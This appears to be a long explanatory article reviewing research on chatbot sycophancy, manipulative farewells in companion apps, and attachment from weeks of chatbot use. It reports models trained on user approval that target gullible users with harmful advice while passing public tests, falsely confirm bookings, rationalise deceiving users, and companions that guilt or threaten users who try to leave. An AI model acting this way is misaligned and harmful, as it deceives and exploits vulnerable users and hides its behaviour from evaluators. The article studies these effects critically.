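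Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose it talks to 100 people, two of them gameable. If it gives everyone sound advice, 98 approve, compared with two if it encourages everyone. It can please all 100 only by telling the two groups apart, so training keeps pushing it to do so as long as any clue distinguishes them. The same thing happened when the users' descriptions differed in ways other than gullibility.

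This is personalisation, the same ability that lets a chatbot explain fractions differently to a child and an accountant. Training on paid raters is less likely to produce it, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. The model can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't single out the lonely or credulous ones.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. Williams and colleagues used public tests to check their models for sycophancy and toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores didn't change. A general test rarely contains the cues that set off the behaviour, so an evaluator would have to examine conversations like those in the training data.

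### Why the remedies partly failed

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. A developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

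The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions. One used a general instruction, one a list of principles, and one a five-point scale of harm. The fourth kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. The filter rarely flagged this, and users would find it harder to recognise than a false confirmation, which they would discover on reaching the airport.

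The filter recognised most of the blatant cases in therapy talk and politics. The model still learned to behave harmfully because it generalised from borderline conversations that got through.

Shapira and colleagues propose adjusting the score instead of the data. They subtract a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the antibiotics example, taking 0.41 off the agreeing reply's score would cancel its advantage. The chatbot would still agree 30% of the time, because the penalty only keeps agreement from increasing. The developer must also know when the user is wrong, which is far easier to judge with antibiotics than with a family quarrel.

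Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of an automated judge. They chose twenty values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour flattery. When the judge's instructions stressed these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

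### What simulated feedback can't show

Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are. They concede that the setting in which the model advises users on actions is unrealistic, because they made every simulated user who took the harmful step enjoy it. They didn't train the model on feedback from real people because that would have been expensive and, for topics such as drug use, possibly unethical.

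Their best answer is the 2% result, because it means the concern no longer depends on most people behaving like the simulated users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real raters that wrong answers were right. The study supports the general mechanism, though in a much less dangerous setting.

The experiment did not settle whether planning ahead makes a model behave worse, as it did in the simulations of recommender systems. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model behaved no worse than it did with one or two steps. They expect better methods to change this.

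### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data probably played a part, but this has not been proven. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the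 company's earlier explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called "the wrong call". An A/B test based on approval was badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because flattery would improve the result.

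The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block future models over personality problems, even if the A/B tests looked good.

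### How later models score

Newer models do better on their makers' sycophancy tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark page, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, where lower is better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. It was also slightly more likely to be a "wet blanket", discouraging or moralising more than it should, so efforts to reduce flattery can go too far.

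Companies are difficult to rank on sycophancy because they use different tests and don't always publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. It does include scores for emotional reliance, a related problem, on which the new main model was largely comparable with its predecessor. OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without reporting the results.

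A model that flatters users less can still be dishonest in other ways. Anthropic found in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 followed instructions in system prompts to state low-harm falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did. In these cases, the model was yielding to the company that deploys it rather than to the user.

Giving a chatbot information about its user also affects how much it agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited sycophancy, and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points when a profile of the user came before the message. A long analytical text in the same position slightly reduced such agreement, so the extra length did not cause the rise. This result goes further than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which the company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that there was no evidence of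 a broad effect. Tests that give a model no information about the user may therefore understate how sycophantic it is in ordinary use.

Users' wording also affects how sycophantic a chatbot is. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when people made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when the statements were in the first person. "Is this email rude?" should therefore get a more candid reply than "I think this email is fine."

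### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Sycophancy is easiest to check when it involves factual errors. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls social sycophancy, or approval of the user's actions and self-image. A chatbot can flatter a user this way even while contradicting her. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it has both contradicted and flattered her.

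They first compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with people. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, while the average model appears to have done so about 87% of the time, more than twice as often. The published summary gives the difference as "49% more often", which would normally mean an increase from 39% to about 58%, but the figure appears to be in percentage points. The article's chart shows each model's difference from the human baseline, and Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, notes that the highest model reached 94%, or 55 percentage points above that baseline.

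The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply said that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

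In the third test, on statements about harmful or illegal acts such as forging a signature, models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that either clearly endorsed or clearly rejected it. For the typical model, replies to only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements did either, so the 47% is not a share of all the acts. The rate for the general advice questions also leaves out unclear replies, and counts 885 of 3,027 for the typical model.

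The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) took its human baseline from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. A user's friends might be more inclined than these advisers to take her side, so chatbots may differ less from the people she would otherwise have asked.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. In each experiment, one group got replies that endorsed their conduct and the other got replies that disapproved of it. The table shows how much the first group's average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed from the second's.

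| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Were willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dilemmas. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Cheng and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the difference.

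No group received neutral advice, so the differences between groups combine the effects of flattery and criticism. The results would look the same if the disapproving replies made people more contrite and the endorsements did nothing. The researchers explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, which made a true midpoint hard to find. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single session, not whether they later made peace.

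People preferred the chatbot that took their side, rating its replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusting it somewhat more. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, though the experiments didn't test whether they would actually return more often over weeks of use. If ordinary users click the thumbs-up in the same way, training on those clicks will favour the chatbot that makes them less willing to apologise.

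Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but the reply influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. A warm, human-like style made no measurable difference to that judgement either, so making a flattering chatbot sound more mechanical would probably not reduce the harm.

### Whether sycophancy is manipulation when nobody intends it

OpenAI says it did not intend the effects of its April update, and its quick withdrawal of the update supports this. The flattery was therefore not manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, since they require intent, but it was by Klenk's definition if it was there because users liked it.

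Marcia Baron's standard of recklessness depends on what the company knew. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it released the update despite its testers' unease. But their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The release looks careless, but it is debatable whether it was reckless. A company that trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings today without testing for sycophancy would have a much weaker excuse.

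Carroll and colleagues would test a model for intent by checking whether it finds new ways to keep its influence when conditions change. The booking experiment is a partial example, since filtering out lies led to a model that discouraged bookings instead. However, the two behaviours came from separate training runs. They show that training on approval can produce a different behaviour that earns the same reward, without the model having planned anything.

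Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for users, and it was often willing to deceive them for that purpose. It rarely stated a harmful motive. This reasoning may not be evidence of an intention to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to rationalise whatever earned approval.

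Users can find flattery hard to recognise. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own side of the story.

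## What chatbots say to keep a conversation going

Autoplay starts the next episode whether or not the viewer is still watching. A chatbot can tailor its response to a user who is trying to leave, because its replies depend on what the user has just typed. Someone who has mentioned an exam may get a different reply from someone who has mentioned a divorce, and the company doesn't need to write either reply in advance.

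### Dark patterns in dialogue

People often tell a chatbot they are leaving, which they have no reason to do when they close a feed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations from two public chatbots and an earlier experiment for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Between 12% and 23% of the conversations contained such a phrase, depending on the source, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. When a user says goodbye, the company is about to lose her attention, but the chatbot can still reply before she closes the app.

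Manipulative replies are also hard to pick out. A countdown clock stays in the same place on a page, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Watchdog* that manipulative replies in a chat are mixed in with helpful ones. Users can't know in advance which replies to distrust.

Some of these replies arise without anyone designing them. Training may reward manipulation, for instance when its goal is engagement, or a model may imitate manipulative text in its training data. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, takes both explanations from Carroll and colleagues' work on manipulation, one of 28 studies in a review of conversational AI and dark patterns. In another of those studies, language models given neutral requests for websites consistently produced pages with at least one deceptive pattern, such as a hidden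 opt-out. Chatbots may similarly have learned to plead with users from the way lovers talk in novels and forums.

### A map of possible patterns

The taxonomy that Joshi and colleagues published in May 2026 sorts its 37 patterns into five groups. The table gives one pattern from each.

| Group | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Just Between You and Us: implying that a disclosure stays private | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret, although company staff may read chats |
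| Informationally misleading design | Reduced Friction: making one choice easier than another | ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "keep chatting" and small text for the way out |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Gamification: adding points, streaks or rewards | Replika, a companion app, rewards users who log in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | Playacting: pretending to have feelings or experiences | A companion chatbot claims to have watched a film and discusses what it liked |
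| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Bait and Switch: offering one thing and delivering less | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that he or she could not open without paying |

The examples come from published cases and the researchers' own test conversations. The taxonomy includes patterns that are possible, whether or not they are common, and the researchers found no cases of some of them. They know of no chatbot that makes people pay to keep something they already have, such as a companion's memories of them, though they think a company could do it.

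Other entries are debatable. The examples of "Privacy Zuckering", or prompting people to share more than they meant to, include ChatGPT and Claude asking for a room's dimensions after a question about furniture. A good furniture salesman would ask the same thing. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can help, but worry more about chatbots that keep asking.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

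De Freitas and colleagues measured how often companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional manipulation. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps, 1,200 in all. GPT-4o first played the user for four exchanges of small talk, and then the researchers' software or staff sent a line from a preset list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

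The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Unlike the other five apps, it sold no premium extras at the time. The published figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31%.

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that leaving would hurt it (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something they would miss (16%). In 13%, it wrote as though the user could not leave without its permission, for example by pretending to grab their arm, and in 3% it ignored the goodbye. These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

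The differences between apps suggest that companies' choices matter, but they could also reflect which characters were tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. Some of these may have been written to be possessive, and a user who chooses a jealous character might be disappointed if it said goodbye politely.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a ready-made goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange on an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

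| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

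De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. This must refer to the number of messages after the hint, although the averages in the table give a ratio closer to 16. Measured in time, the increase was about sixfold. The multiples are large because hardly anyone stays after a neutral farewell. The most effective line added just over three short messages and 82 seconds to a 15-minute chat.

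Many people who kept typing after a manipulative line were still trying to leave. In three quarters of the 250 such conversations the researchers read, the participant repeated that they were leaving. One participant, told that the chatbot existed only for its user, replied "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". More than 40% answered politely. When the chatbot tried to restrain one person, they offered to come back after eight that evening.

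Paid sessions like this experiment often differ from ordinary use. Participants had only just met Jessie and said goodbye when the software told them to, so they may have been more willing to linger than someone in a hurry, or less attached than someone who has used the app for a year. The experiment also measured only one goodbye, so it doesn't show whether these replies bring people back the next day.

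### Curiosity, anger and the cost to the company

People seemed to stay out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint that there was more to say raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint leaves a gap in what the user knows, and she has to reply to fill it. It worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15.

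Anger seems to explain part of the response to the other lines. Angrier participants sent more messages but did not stay longer, as one would expect if they were pausing to tell the chatbot off. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on curiosity, because the researchers measured anger in only one experiment, while the curiosity result held up in a second. Guilt explained none of the effect, but participants had spent only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot and so had little to feel guilty about.

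Begging and grabbing could be expensive for a company. They raised people's intention to stop using the app by 24 and 28 points, and made them more inclined to warn others and to say that the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook had none of these effects, although participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Participants stated these intentions after reading a brief exchange, and few of them are likely to sue.

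If real customers react in the same way, a company that ran an A/B test counting both messages and cancellations would drop the begging and keep the hook. Following Narayanan and colleagues' advice to track retention as well as clicks would not reveal the problem. The hook in the experiment was a preset line with nothing particular behind it, which weakens the defense that a friend might also remember one more thing at the door.

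### General assistants

Companion apps sell a relationship, so their replies may differ from those of general assistants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts, each meant to provoke one of six kinds of dark pattern. Three language models judged the replies and found the intended pattern in 48% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, which suggests that training affects how often these patterns appear.

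The 48% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to bring out the behaviour. All the models are also out of date, and Kran and colleagues tested them without the private system prompts that companies add to their products. Some of the categories stretch the idea of a dark pattern. "Harmful generation", for instance, covers help with misinformation or crime, which may hurt other people but does not trick the user who asked for it.

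*DarkBench* found "user retention" in 77% of replies to the prompts for that category. The category counts attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, and doesn't cover attempts to stop users from saying goodbye. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, *DarkBench* measures propensity under provocation but not efficacy, since no person read the replies and decided whether to stay.

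A newer test, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), has a checklist that matches conversation-prolonging tactics more closely. A judging model looks for signs such as cliffhangers, topics left open for next time, guilt about the user's absence, requests to report back, and phrases like "I'm always here for you". Several of these are ordinary courtesy between people, so the judge has to decide which went beyond what the user wanted. The instructions have separate guidance for users who explicitly asked for a chatty friend or companion.

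In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a milder routine in real conversations. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and drew on interviews with users of other chatbots. They found that ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it and then offer to do more, such as suggest other ways to cook potatoes, a pattern they call a "validate-inform-extend loop". The histories show that the loop is common, but not that it makes people stay longer.

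An offer of more potato recipes is easy to ignore, because the user already has her answer. Joshi and colleagues describe a more troubling version in which ChatGPT ended a reply by mentioning something it had left out and offering to reveal it. Like the hint in the farewell experiment, this requires the user to send another message to get information the chatbot could have given her already.

### When the user is in a relationship with the chatbot

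Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Comforting an anxious friend benefits the friendship. Comforting a chatbot that claims to be anxious takes the same effort, but the messages also count as engagement, and on some apps they use up a paid allowance.

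The idea comes partly from a study published in September 2026. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some participants had chosen companion apps, but others had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so a general assistant can become a companion even if it isn't sold as one.

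Several of the chatbots asked users to look after them. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user who sometimes deleted such pleas by asking for a new reply, then felt bad about it. Guilt may therefore matter more in a long relationship than it did in a 15-minute experiment.

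Other chatbots started arguments. One woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and "block" her until she won him back. She used up her free messages much faster during these quarrels and then had to pay to continue. Such quarrels can make money, but they may not be designed to, since the pattern of jealousy and reconciliation could also come from romantic fiction and the paywall appears whenever a user runs out of free messages.

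In the most extreme case, a 21-year-old woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, and it told her it would kill itself if she left. She has been afraid to try another AI relationship since. Another user had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the fiction rather than an attempt to keep customers, but the company could still have blocked it.

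Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence is what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show how much was due to the company's instructions, the training, the character's author or the user's own earlier messages. It also can't show how common such messages are, because it comes from 16 people who chose which excerpts to share. Some participants valued their chatbots. One autistic man thought a companion that claimed to share his experience of an unsympathetic family was worth $40.

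*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who had fallen into delusions while using chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. This is a correlation in an unusual group. Romantic talk may keep people writing, but people who are already absorbed are also more likely to turn romantic.

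### Whether warnings help

A second program could watch for manipulative replies that users may miss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a language model detects a dark pattern. They tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and prepare a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern at ten set points, and after each one the participant had to accept or reject the chatbot's recommendation.

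They divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. The dog warned the last two groups. One could dismiss its warnings with a click, and the other had to answer them in writing.

| Help | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
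| Live warning, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Live warning, written answer required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning produced a statistically significant reduction. In one decision, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" although it cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the unaided group chose it, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings. Requiring people to write an answer had no detectable benefit, but the two kinds of live warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra effort did harm.

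The warnings changed people's behaviour but did not make them better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, and 80% never correctly flagged one. People who saw dismissable warnings flagged about as few messages as the unaided group, and afterwards reported no more manipulation than that group. Earlier research on dark patterns had found that some people recognised the influence and gave in anyway, whereas warned participants in this study resisted more often without reporting that they had recognised it.

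One possible explanation is that the warnings make people warier of everything. The detector was imperfect, and in the group with dismissable warnings it issued about four per person when the script contained no manipulation. The researchers measured compliance only where the chatbot was steering people, so the 18-point reduction may have come with a tendency to reject good suggestions too.

The experiment also can't show how strongly each pattern influenced people. Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, more than for any other pattern, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that flattery is powerful. But no group received the same suggestions without the flattery, and many people might have accepted them anyway. The choices also had no real consequences, because participants didn't have to stay in the hotel.

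None of the ten manipulations tried to stop a participant from leaving, so it remains untested whether a warning would help someone say goodbye to a chatbot companion she loves. She might not want software monitoring the conversation. A monitor also has to read every message, and one that identified which users follow advice most readily would be valuable to anyone who wanted to exploit them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want such software to run on the user's own device, which their prototype does not yet do.

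Changing the chatbot would protect people who never install a monitor. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully and stop attaching a question to every reply. Joshi and colleagues would keep simulated emotion off by default. Users who want the jealous vampire could still turn that emotion on, and everyone else could say goodnight without the chatbot trying to keep them talking.

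## Attachment and dependence over weeks of chatbot use

Participants in the goodbye experiment had used their chatbot for 15 minutes, which leaves little time to become attached. Other trials have followed people through weeks of regular chats to test whether they come to depend on a chatbot and whether they benefit from using it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, meaning the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, meaning the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together. Someone who enjoys a café goes back, and stops going when the coffee gets worse. In addiction, wanting can persist after liking fades, so a gambler can still feel driven to play the machines long after they have stopped being much fun. This is a sign of dependence because people normally stop doing something as they enjoy it less.

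Excitement also fades in a long marriage while attachment deepens, and few people would call that an addiction, so the same pattern in chatbot users does not prove they are addicted. To tell addiction from ordinary attachment, researchers also need to know what the person gets from the relationship.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In one, 2,028 people signed up to chat with a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

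Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned three things: how relationship-seeking the model was, whether people discussed their own lives or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. A relationship-seeking model acts as if it were building a personal bond. It jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences of its own and shows interest in the user.

Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's level of friendliness with a steering vector. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the model's list partway through the calculation. Suppose the model's list is just (0.2, 0.5) and the vector is (0.4, −0.1). Adding half the vector gives (0.4, 0.45), and subtracting all of it gives (−0.2, 0.6). The researchers trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies,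 one friendly and one formal, until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely.

The researchers used five settings, from −1 (most formal) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Written instructions could also have made the model friendlier, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style, instructed models moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models hardly moved.

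Besides changing the model's warmth, the vector made it much more sycophantic on a standard test as the setting rose. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to the chatbot's agreement with them.

### What four weeks of chatting did

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two formal ones. Each result is either an average over the four weeks or a measurement taken at the end, and all scales run from 0 to 100.

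| Participants' rating | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher on engagingness than formal ones in the first session, but 4 points higher by the twentieth. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models, and the rest from people warming to the formal ones. A developer that trains on users' reactions to a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later.

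By contrast, sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may not reflect steadily growing attachment. But everyone faced the same loss, and people with relationship-seeking models were still sadder about it.

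Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the relationship-seeking models. One would expect people to feel more understood as a friendship deepens, so Kirk and colleagues see the pattern as closer to dependence than to the mellowing of a marriage.

At the end of the month, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. 44% said goodbye, though it took time and earned them no extra pay. Some of this must be politeness. After a single session, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which corresponds to about 28% of people, so a month of chatting seems to have made goodbyes more likely. However, participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and goodbyes were not clearly more common with relationship-seeking models overall.

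The evidence on whether people intend to seek AI companionship in future is firmer because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. After four weeks, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model were more inclined to seek it than people who had talked to a formal one. A single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later. The researchers did not report whether anyone acted on their stated intentions.

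The averages also hide large differences between people. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting both rose over the month. Another 23% showed the worrying combination, in which they liked the chatbot less but each week felt sadder that the chats were over. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a formal one, about one more fell into this group. When the comparison also switched the topic from politics to personal matters, the increase was one in every 11. The classification counts any rise or fall, however small, so it shows the direction of change and is not a diagnosis.

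Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a machine gushes or claims to have had a childhood. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to maximise engagement would therefore end up near the level that also produces the most attachment. Many companies may already be close to it. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade replies from 100 models, and the typical model released in 2025 matched a setting of about +0.3.

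### Memory, personal topics and health

Memory made little difference. In half of the conversations, the software gave the model summaries of what the user had said before. Participants rated this version's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without summaries, but they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their health was no different. They saw it as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and AI in general as somewhat more conscious (4.5 points).

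One explanation is that people can mistake a chatbot's warmth for memory. Even when the chatbot remembered nothing, people felt that it knew them better if the model was relationship-seeking. If so, removing memory would do little to prevent attachment, at least in the first month. Years of shared history might have more effect than four weeks of summaries.

Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood after each chat, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on an index of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, where the difference from formal models was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but tiny average benefits or harms. The result applies only to people in the general population who chatted briefly, and is weak evidence about users in crisis, some of whose deaths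 have led to lawsuits.

People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had chatted only once, while the political group was somewhat better off. If that comparison between the two trials is sound, talking about feelings did no harm, but people might have benefited more from spending the time on a livelier discussion.

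### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the trial together. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, a much larger loss than in the British trials.

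On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The most widely repeated finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers controlled for participants' starting scores, but they did not assign anyone to heavy or light use. A breakup in week two, for example, could have made a participant both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Even the heaviest users averaged no more than 28 minutes a day, and the average across all participants was about five.

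At the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But voice also made people talk for about one to two minutes longer a day. Comparing only people with equal use leaves out any effect of that extra time, and the groups compared are no longer the randomly assigned ones.

Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than conversations on topics they chose themselves. This seems to contradict the British trial, in which Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations increased reliance. But the studies used different comparison groups. People who choose their own topics may talk about exactly the things that create a bond, whereas people debating government policy probably won't. The studies also used different measures. Fang and colleagues asked about needing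 the chatbot and being upset without it, while Kirk and colleagues counted taking its advice as reliance.

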